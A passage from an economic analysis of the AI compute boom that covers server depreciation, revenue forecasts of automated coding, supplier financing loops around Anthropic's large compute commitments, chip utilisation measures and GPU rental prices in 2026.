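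This check could be wrong in either direction. Some of the $51.1 billion paid for buildings, which last much longer than servers, so less revenue is needed each year to cover their cost. But some of it will have replaced old machines, which keeps existing customers without adding sales.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies have to estimate how long their servers will last, and the estimate has a big effect on reported profit. If a company spreads the cost of $100 billion of servers evenly over six years, it records $16.7 billion of depreciation a year. Over three years, it would record $33.3 billion a year. It pays the same cash either way, so a longer assumed life makes its profits look better without making the servers any more likely to earn back their cost.

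In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the biggest technology companies of understating depreciation to flatter their earnings. He estimated that the total would reach $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, releases a new generation roughly every two years, and rents for older ones fall. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked about the previous generation, Hopper, that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development as a reason.

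By contrast, Meta that same year lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in November 2025 that its Nvidia A100 chips, launched in 2020, were fully booked. It had also re-let a batch of newer H100s for 95% of the original price. Companies can move older chips to less demanding work, such as running smaller models, once newer ones take over training frontier models.

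CoreWeave's evidence is better than an accounting assumption because customers were paying those rents. But chips were scarce, and almost any working chip earns money in a shortage. If the boom ended, there would be far more chips to rent and fewer customers. Old chips would also be at a disadvantage wherever electricity is limited, because a new chip does more work with the same power. An owner might then scrap machines that still worked.

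Both sides could be right, because a chip can stay in use for six years and still not pay for itself. Suppose its earnings fall by 30% a year as better chips arrive. To earn a 10% return over six years, $100 billion of these chips would have to earn $43 billion in the first year, falling to $7 billion in the sixth. Chips that lasted only three years but had steady earnings would need to earn slightly less than $43 billion each year. Evidence that old chips are still running therefore doesn't settle the dispute. We would need to know how far their rents fall, including after the shortage ends.

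### Do the customers gain anything?

Customers can spend a lot on AI before they know whether it helps them. If many are only experimenting, the labs' revenue may not last long enough to pay for the chips.

National statistics so far show little sign of large gains from AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data-centre buildout and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised US output by about 0.6% through extra demand. Furman believes higher productivity is also beginning to make a small difference, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate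 the spread of generative AI.

*AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) reports that in July Furman divided companies into three groups. Some have assigned many people to find uses for AI and have so far become less productive. Most have barely started using it. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Furman expects the other groups to catch up. The economist Ilian Mihov is more sceptical. Mihov calculates that American productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain, and that this part turned negative in 2026.

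These statistics are a weak test of whether the labs' customers gain, because the labs' sales are still small compared with the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined third-quarter sales come to $108 billion at an annual rate, about a third of 1% of US output. Even if all their customers were American and gained twice what they paid, the total gain would be around two-thirds of 1%, which economists would struggle to separate from everything else that affects productivity. Small national gains are therefore compatible with satisfied customers, though they would be harder to reconcile with sales ten times as large.

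Existing customers' spending is more informative. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying roughly nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the past twelve months. Companies don't usually increase spending on a failed trial ninefold, so this suggests many of them found AI useful. But a company in Furman's first group, with hundreds of staff trying things out, would also have a rapidly growing bill. The evidence would be better if customers kept their spending up after the trials ended, or signed long contracts without large discounts.

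### What revenue can show about a takeoff

Outside revenue is evidence against the boom being pure speculation, but it helps much less in telling research-driven spending from customer-driven spending. The earlier Bayes example started with invented probabilities of 20% for research, 40% for customers and 40% for expectations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strong sales have an 80% chance of appearing if the cause is research, 90% if it is customers and 30% if it is expectations. Strong sales would then raise the probability of research to 25% and of customers to 56%, and lower that of expectations to 19%.

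The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has nevertheless used revenue to forecast automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

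They first fitted a curve to past data, in which the leading developer's annualised revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached Automated Coder, and calculated when continued progress would take it there. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow and took five- to sevenfold a year as the current rate. If Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47% continued for a year, its revenue would multiply by 4.6, a little below that range.

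This forecast depends heavily on how fast revenue grows, and less on the guessed revenue threshold for the Automated Coder. If revenue starts at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and grows sixfold annually, it would reach $1 trillion in 18 months and $3 trillion in 25 months, so tripling the threshold adds only seven months. If revenue merely doubled each year, even the $1 trillion threshold would be almost four years away. Hardly any large company has ever sustained sixfold annual growth.

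Revenue is easier for outsiders to check than research speed, and it reflects work that customers pay AI to do outside benchmarks. But a lab could earn $1 trillion while its AI still needed human engineers, and competition could keep prices low even as AI became very capable. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their curve leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers. They also acknowledge that revenue may not grow exponentially. They gave more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

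Their revenue method produced dates similar to those from coding speed and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which they found somewhat encouraging. I would put little weight on the agreement, because the same people guessed the threshold for each method and concede that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The biggest reason was a direct estimate of research speed at Anthropic, and they did not list revenue among their methods.

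A takeoff could also make a lab's revenue grow more slowly. The lab might move chips from customers to research, as in the earlier example with a fixed stock of chips. It might also keep its best model for its own researchers instead of selling it. Anthropic describes similar aims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making automated AI research the core of the business plan, with the warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. But a company can have such a plan long before its AI speeds up any research.

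Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue, but without them growth would have been only 52%. Mowshowitz points to customers' dislike of some of its models, stronger competition from OpenAI and possibly the time of year. Someone who believed a takeoff had begun could instead attribute the slowdown to Anthropic moving compute into research.

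Anthropic cut its prices, which fits competition for customers better than a shortage of compute to serve them, although a lab may also cut prices when its models become cheaper to run.

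## How much of the demand is paid for by the suppliers themselves?

AI labs earn revenue from customers, but they also get money from the companies that sell them computing power. In a financing loop, a supplier funds a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion when it went public in November 2026. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All seven make or rent out equipment that AI labs depend on.

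### How the loops work

In the simplest case, a chipmaker buys shares in a lab and the lab spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Sometimes the money passes through a cloud company first. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes a November 2025 deal in which Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft buys many of its AI chips from Nvidia, so some of Nvidia's money could return to Nvidia through Microsoft.

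A cloud company can also make its investment depend on the lab's use of its services. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon agreed in April to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion on top of an initial $5 billion. Anthropic gets the extra money in $5 billion steps as it reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

Warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, work more like a discount. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. At $200 a share, the whole package would be worth about $32 billion.

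Suppliers can also lend to their customers. Broadcom leases Google-designed AI chips (TPUs) to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of the rent in IOUs called notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and settled the debt after five years, it would owe $1.56 billion.

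A supplier can also guarantee someone else's loan. In July, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, described a chip-leasing deal in which Broadcom guaranteed about $29 billion of roughly $35 billion of debt. The supplier pays nothing unless the borrower defaults, so a guarantee can increase sales now and losses later.

### Netting out a loop

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab buys $10 billion of the chipmaker's chips, and outside customers pay the lab $4 billion that year. The accounts below leave out the costs of making and running the chips.

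| | Reported revenue | Change in cash | Other assets gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | $10bn | $0 | $10bn of shares in the lab |
| Lab | $4bn | +$4bn | $10bn of chips |
| Total | $14bn | +$4bn | |

The two companies together report $14 billion of revenue, but only $4 billion of it came from outside. To remove the circular spending, we treat them as a single company and count only what outsiders pay it, so the investment and the chip purchase cancel out.

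The chipmaker's $10 billion of sales is real, since the lab has the chips. But customers' money could have paid for at most $4 billion of them, so the chipmaker funded at least $6 billion of its own sales. If it hadn't, the lab might have raised the $6 billion from another investor and ordered just as many chips, but the order would still have depended on an investor's expectations rather than on present customers.

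A single year is also too short to judge whether the purchase makes sense. If customers pay $4 billion a year for five years and the chips cost $1 billion a year to run, the lab gets back $15 billion on the $10 billion it spent, a return of about 15% a year. If customers pay half as much, it gets back $5 billion. The chipmaker then loses money on its shares in the lab and probably loses the lab's next order.

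### The main links

Anthropic's loops are the easiest to check because its prospectus gives many of the terms. The table combines Zinner's account with figures from the final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic shares bought in 2026 | Further funding |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $20.0bn | About $10bn, partly dependent on Anthropic's revenue |
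| Nvidia | $10.0bn | |
| Amazon | $5.0bn | Up to $15bn, dependent on computing capacity |
| AMD | $2.5bn | Up to $2.5bn under a supply agreement |
| Broadcom | $1.0bn | Up to $42bn of notes for rent |
| Microsoft | $1.0bn | |
| Micron and TSMC | $1.5bn | |

These purchases add up to $41 billion. Some of the sums differ from earlier announcements and reports. Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion but bought only $1 billion of shares at the offering. In May, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) cited a report that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years. The November filing gives a minimum of $121.3 billion over about seven years. The two figures may cover different contracts.

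OpenAI's best-known circular deal, with Nvidia, also shrank. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's share of the funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026 was $30 billion. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and rents computing power to it.

The smaller GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, mostly rent out Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia supports some of them too. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. That helps CoreWeave borrow to buy more Nvidia chips.

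### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's minimum payments to the three big clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), except for Microsoft's, which the final prospectus raised from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gives the Broadcom and AMD figures from a September draft. The figure for Nscale and Lambda comes from another draft, discussed in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026).

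| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3bn | 2026-2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | 2026-2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2bn | 2026-2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom leases | About $161.2bn | Mostly five years | Only after a default |
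| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | To 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86bn | | Partly |
| AMD | Over $20bn | | |
| Extra TPU capacity | $125-150bn (estimate) | 2028-2031 | Depends on delivery and other conditions |

Published totals for these commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they include different contracts. The $518 billion in the September draft matches the sum of the contracts at the time with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX, counting SpaceX's at its maximum. By the public filing of October 26, that maximum had risen from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the five largest contracts came to $551 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total close to this.

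The $750 billion that Parekh discusses includes about $450 billion of cloud contracts, over $160 billion of Broadcom leases and up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. Mowshowitz put the commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. The five largest contracts plus AMD, Nscale, Lambda and the extra TPU capacity total $782 billion to $807 billion, so a total of that size probably includes payments that Anthropic was not yet obliged to make.

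On November 2 Anthropic published its own total for the first time. Rijo reports that its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is the best of the totals, but it leaves out some possible payments, including those for the extra TPU capacity, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts at another $150-175 billion altogether.

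The $895.4 billion also seems to include only a small part of the SpaceX contract. Anthropic expected $69.8 billion of the total to fall due in the year after September 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) attributes about $45.8 billion of that year's payments to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what Anthropic would have to pay SpaceX before it could leave the contract. Counting the SpaceX contract in full and adding the excluded payments would bring the total to over $1.1 trillion.

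### How much is non-cancellable?

Almazora reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion however much computing it uses. This fits the contracts, since Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom accounted for $413.7 billion, or about 80%, of that total. The wider November total of $895.4 billion includes more flexible arrangements, so the same four suppliers account for only $437.4 billion, or 49%, of it.

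According to *Anthropic, Amended*, another $213.8 billion depends on suppliers obtaining finance, buildings or approvals, or comes with rights to cancel. This leaves about $244 billion of other leases and purchases, some of which is probably firm, so the non-cancellable share is between a half and three-quarters.

Even a firm commitment brings in no revenue until the cloud company delivers the capacity. Commitments along the supply chain also overlap. Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments, some of which will buy the machines that Anthropic has committed to rent. Adding the two companies' commitments would count those machines twice.

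### From cash flow to outside money

The four hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of cash flow and have plenty left over. Fitzgerald shows that their combined twelve-month free cash flow fell 70% over the past year, to $62 billion. Most of that fall came in the latest quarter, as the figure was still $151 billion three months earlier. Part of the fall may be temporary. Google's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter because, on top of its capex, it built up stocks of TPU systems for sale and paid a European Commission fine.

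Companies are now raising more money from outside. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In August Broadcom was in talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to borrow more than $60 billion to finance chips for Anthropic and others, according to Dina's *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (2026). Meta is paying for only 20% of two data-centre projects expected to cost $41 billion, so other investors have to provide about $33 billion. Meta will lease the data centres once they are ready.

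Outside finance makes the boom more sensitive to expectations, because lenders and shareholders can refuse to provide more even if present sales hold up. But negative free cash flow doesn't mean that Amazon or Google is in trouble, because their existing businesses still bring in a lot of cash and they could end the shortfall by building less. Doing so would hurt suppliers that had counted on their orders.

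The smaller GPU clouds have less revenue to draw on. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue. That value equals 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Google's parent company, 39% at Broadcom and 63% at SpaceX. At Nscale it is about 23 times revenue. Nscale must therefore grow many times larger to deliver what it has sold, and it can't pay for that growth out of current sales.

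Shares in GPU clouds fell steeply in October 2026. Lower share prices make it more expensive for these companies to raise money, which can slow their building, but the fall doesn't show that customers want less AI. Investors may instead have been worried about construction. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data-centre projects that companies or authorities had delayed, withdrawn or blocked during the year. Investors may also have been worried about competition from large cloud companies. Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts that customers who spend on AI also buy more of AWS's ordinary services, which gives a large cloud company an advantage over one that mainly rents out GPUs.

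### When supplier finance is harmless

Suppliers in other industries often finance their customers. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. If the final buyers pay, the supplier gets its money back and has made the sale sooner. Lucent's loans to telecom carriers went wrong because too many of the borrowers didn't have enough paying customers.

So far Anthropic passes this test quite well. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 1.8 times its compute and infrastructure costs. Mowshowitz calculates that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. So it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money, far less than its customers had paid it. Parekh also reports that Anthropic asked its big cloud partners for more capacity than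 they were willing to provide, which would be odd if they had been inventing demand to increase their own sales.

The bills are about to get much larger, however. Anthropic expects to owe $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its commitments through 2030 total $451.6 billion. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sales raised another $117.6 billion before fees. If it spent all of this on its commitments, it would still need $202 billion, or about $48 billion a year.

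Flat sales would almost cover that. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year. Its costs other than computing, without the donation charge, are running at about $23 billion, which together with the $48 billion makes $71 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it leaves out taxes, new contracts and any rise in other costs. Anthropic would also have nothing left to cover the $449 billion due after 2030. But the estimate suggests that Anthropic could pay its suppliers for several years without raising more money from them, as long as its customers don't leave.

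By contrast, if revenue halved, the shortfall would be about $37 billion a year. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. Anthropic signed the large Google and Amazon contracts after that, and outsiders can't check whether those contracts meet the same standard.

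OpenAI does much worse on this test, because investors, including some of its suppliers, have to cover more than half of what it spends.

Financing a lab with loans or leases is more dangerous than buying its shares, because the lab has to keep paying even when sales are poor. Nvidia can lose its whole $10 billion investment in Anthropic, but Anthropic can't default on shares. Broadcom and the lenders behind it are more exposed to a default than Nvidia is.

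Shareholdings can still spread losses from AI companies to their suppliers. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic's customers left, Amazon could lose part of the value of its stake and some of its expected cloud revenue at the same time.

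### Would suppliers finance a takeoff?

Supplier financing is better evidence of who would lose money in a downturn than of why a lab wants chips. If AI were speeding up a lab's research, the lab might want more chips than its sales could pay for, and suppliers would have good reason to fund it. But they might also fund a lab that had only persuaded them that a speed-up was coming. The known conditions on Google's and Amazon's funding for Anthropic concern revenue and computing capacity, and Anthropic could meet them even if AI did none of its research.

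Minimum payments could make falling sales look like the start of a takeoff to someone who saw only the share of Anthropic's compute going to research. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute they had been using, so giving it to researchers would cost little extra. Research's share would then rise, as it might if AI had made research more productive.

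## Are the chips in use, and does full use prove anything?

High utilisation is weaker evidence of demand than it sounds, because a lab can give its researchers any chips that customers no longer need. The word "utilisation" is also ambiguous, because people use it for at least four different measures.

### One cluster, four measures

In a made-up example, a cloud company buys 10,000 chips. It has enough electricity to run 8,000 of them, and customers rent 7,600. Customers run jobs on those chips 80% of the time. During a job, the chips do arithmetic at 40% of their theoretical peak speed.

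| | Chips, or the equivalent | Share of the row above | Share of all chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 10,000 | | 100% |
| Installed and powered | 8,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Rented | 7,600 | 95% | 76% |
| Allocated to jobs, on average | 6,080 | 80% | 61% |
| Working at peak speed | 2,432 | 40% | 24% |

The cloud company can truthfully tell investors that customers have rented 95% of its working capacity, even though the chips do only 24% of the arithmetic they were designed to do.

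Chips reach 40% of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, not because demand is weak. Each wait lasts a fraction of a second, so the owner can't rent that time to anyone else. Meta reported 38-43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Generating text for customers often uses even less of the peak, because the chip has to keep reading the model from memory. If better software raised the share from 40% to 50%, the lab would get a quarter more work from the same chips without changing its capex.

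### What "sold out" means

When cloud companies say they are sold out, they are usually talking about rented capacity. Amazon's cloud arm says it has sold its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). In 2023 its infrastructure head, Prasad Kalyanaraman, promised Andy Jassy that the shortage would be over by 2027. 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* reports, based on internal documents and a recorded staff meeting, that Amazon now expects demand to exceed capacity in 2027 too.

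A company can be sold out because demand is enormous or because it charges less than customers would pay. Much of the capacity Amazon has sold for 2028 doesn't exist yet, and some of it will go to labs like Anthropic, whose customers can leave at short notice. The claim that Amazon has sold this capacity is still evidence that large buyers have signed contracts, which most telecom carriers couldn't show when they built their networks.

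Some providers still have capacity to sell. Naver, Korea's biggest internet company, is building a 200-megawatt AI data centre and has signed one customer, for about 20 megawatts, according to Second Order.

Vacancy rates measure the share of finished data-centre space that has no tenant. The property firm CBRE put vacancy in the largest North American markets at 1.6% in the first half of 2025, a record low. But a building counts as occupied once someone leases it, even if the racks inside are empty or switched off.

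### Ordering twice

Shortages encourage customers to order more than they need. Suppose ten customers each need 100 chips and the supplier can make only 800 this year. If it divides the chips in proportion to orders, a customer who orders 100 while the others order 200 gets about 42. So all ten order 200, and each gets 80. The supplier now has orders for 2,000 chips, twice what its customers need. If it expands and delivers 100 to each customer, they cancel the other half of their orders, even though they need as much computing as before.

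A customer can do the same thing by ordering from two suppliers and keeping whichever delivery comes first. Long waits and shortages encourage this double ordering. In June 2026 a buyer of 1,000 chips typically had to wait 12 to 15 months, and every type of chip was sold out for on-demand rental, according to broker research in 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much double ordering happened. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suspect that some AI start-ups committed to more servers than they could use. The start-ups may have double ordered, or they may have overestimated their sales.

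Double ordering costs more when customers can't cancel. Anthropic has little reason to inflate its orders with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, because those contracts require minimum payments. Its SpaceX contract, which is much easier to leave, would be a cheaper way to hold spare capacity. A backlog is better evidence of demand if the contracts are firm and the customer has paid much of the price in advance.

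### Chips without electricity

Some chips can't be used yet because the data centres meant for them aren't ready. In October 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was keeping racks of Nvidia's GB300 systems in warehouses because the data centres had room for them but not enough power. Amazon used to pay for such equipment once it was installed. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership before the racks reach their final site, a change attributed to fierce competition for Nvidia's chips.

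Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of racks this way in August and about $3 billion a month afterwards. Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, notes that Amazon hasn't disclosed how many racks are in storage or for how long. At $3 billion a month, a typical wait of two months would mean $6 billion of idle equipment, while six months would mean $18 billion. Amazon calls storing hardware near its sites "best practice", which is plausible for a short wait.

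Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, raised the same problem in September. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told analysts Broadcom could "ship significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them on time. Memory shortages and late buildings could delay deployment. Tan was still confident of shipping $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, but said customers might not have deployed all 30 gigawatts of them by then.

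So Broadcom could hit its sales forecast while many of its chips sat unused. At Microsoft, by contrast, suppliers' delays kept third-quarter spending below its forecast of at least $50 billion. Construction delays can therefore hold one company's capex below demand and leave another company with chips it can't yet run.

The delays could last. According to Sterling, Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centres will face a power shortfall of 32 gigawatts, or 34%, through 2028. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, also cites slow permits and shortages of equipment and labour.

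Chips can sit unpowered for lack of electricity even when demand for them is strong. In mid-October, when Amazon's racks were in storage, a Goldman Sachs trader wrote that rents for working chips were holding up well, even for Nvidia's old A100. There were more chips than the available power could run, and people wanted to rent more working chips than there were. Carriers, by contrast, could have lit far more of their unused fibre if they had had the traffic.

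The stored chips can't be speeding up research or serving customers yet. If Amazon stopped buying chips ahead of its power supply, its purchases could fall sharply without any change in demand for AI.

### China's idle data centres

China has already had a glut of AI computing capacity. Its data centres were reportedly using only 20-30% of their computing power in 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?*. If that figure were a share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, it would be fairly ordinary even for chips in use. But China was setting up a national cloud service to sell the surplus, and local governments had reportedly cancelled more than 100 data-centre projects in 18 months, so a lot of the capacity probably had no users.

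Local governments had promoted many of these projects because they wanted a new source of growth after the property slump. State-owned companies built some, and private investors with little experience of computing built others. Officials could count a finished data centre as a success even if no one had agreed to rent it.

Many of the centres were in western provinces with cheap land and power. Those locations suit training, which can happen anywhere, but are worse for answering users in Shanghai or Shenzhen quickly. Demand for training was also lower than expected. After DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download, many smaller companies had less reason to train their own. Some operators also had a mix of chips that didn't work well together.

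By late 2026 the big Chinese technology companies were short of chips. Baidu's quarterly capex tripled in a year, and Second Order reports that chip supply, rather than demand, now limits its cloud business. It describes Alibaba's position similarly. The shortage doesn't show that anyone is using the idle centres, because Baidu may need better chips than those centres have, or chips closer to its users.

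### Why a lab can always fill its chips

Researchers rarely run out of experiments to try. Suppose a lab owns 1,000 chips, can't rent them to anyone else, and pays 10 cents an hour for the electricity each one uses. Its best experiments are worth $20 per chip-hour and its worst 50 cents. Even the worst are worth more than the electricity, so the lab runs them all and the chips are always busy. If the lab gets another 1,000 chips, its researchers will think of experiments worth 20 cents per chip-hour, and all 2,000 will be busy too. Utilisation is 100% in both cases, although the second thousand chips were a bad investment.

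Utilisation is similarly unhelpful for deciding where scarce memory should go. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that memory shouldn't sit in personal computers, where people use it 5% of the time, when a data centre could use it almost constantly. But people may value having a laptop ready when they need it more than whatever the data centre would do with the same memory overnight.

Low utilisation is more informative than high utilisation. If a lab leaves working chips idle for months, extra experiments must be worth very little to it, or it lacks the staff or software to run them.

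The price a lab will pay for an extra hour of chip time is better evidence than full use. If the market rent is $5 an hour, a lab with experiments worth 20 cents an hour won't rent more chips, and it should rent out some of its own if its contracts allow. So the rent is roughly what an hour is worth to the least eager renter who still gets a chip.

Parekh reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which SpaceX is now offering to others for about $5 an hour each. At that price, renting them all would cost about $2.2 billion a year. Anthropic could surely have used them all for experiments, but it apparently had better uses for the money. Newer chips may do the same work more cheaply, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic wants less computing overall.

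### What has happened to rents

Rents for AI chips used to fall every year as better ones came out. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and scarce, some customers paid as much as $8 an hour to rent one. By late 2024 it was available for about $2. But in 2026 rents rose for the H100 and for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300.

The table uses the broker research and 龙's figures from the data company Silicon Data. The figures from Ornn, which tracks rental deals, come from Parekh and 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Spot rents are rents for chips available at short notice.

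| Chip | Measure | Rent per hour | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year lease | $1.70 to $2.35 (+38%) | To June 2026 |
| B200 | Silicon Data spot index | $4.29 to $6.01 (+40%) | January low to mid-October 2026 |
| B200 | Ornn index | $6.38 to $8.92 (+40%) | Three months to early December 2026 |
| H200 | Ornn index | −16% | Since early November 2026 |
| B300 | Ornn index | −24% | Since mid-October 2026 |

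Rents are only comparable within one index. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). With a gap that size, using the deal index for September and advertised prices for October would show a 29% rise even if rents hadn't changed.

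High rents make chips extremely profitable for anyone who has the electricity to run them. 中财网 puts the payback time for a B200 at about nine months. At that rate, $100 billion of chips would bring in $133 billion a year, compared with the $23-40 billion a year they would need to earn over a life of three to six years. The nine-month figure probably leaves out electricity, buildings and unrented hours, but even half the profit would normally attract enough new supply to push rents down.

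That may have begun in November. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which is about what its biggest customers already paid. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. A new American rule also stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which should free some of those chips for other customers.

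It is too early to call this a glut. The B200's rent was still 40% higher in early December than three months before, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rents for the two Blackwell chips moving in opposite directions in the last week of November. Supply will keep growing, though. In June JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Nvidia has also promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. If some of these cover chips that nobody rents, as Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave does, the owners have less need to cut rents, and a glut may take longer to lower them.

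Rents on longer contracts reflect what renters expect. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives Silicon Data's figures for the B200 from May to November. Spot rents rose 28%, one-year contracts 22% and two-year contracts 14%. If all three had started at the same price, the rent for the second year alone would have risen about 6%, since 22% and 6% average 14%. Renters seem to have expected most of the shortage to pass within a year or so. If they had expected a takeoff to keep making computing more valuable, they would probably have bid up the second year more.

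### Do rising prices point to faster research?

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggests that rising compute prices could be an early sign of a takeoff. He argues that as AI improves, the price of computing should approach the value of the work that one more AI worker can do. An H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker within the next four years, Todd thinks chips would still be scarce enough for the price of computing to rise towards American office wages of about $50 an hour.

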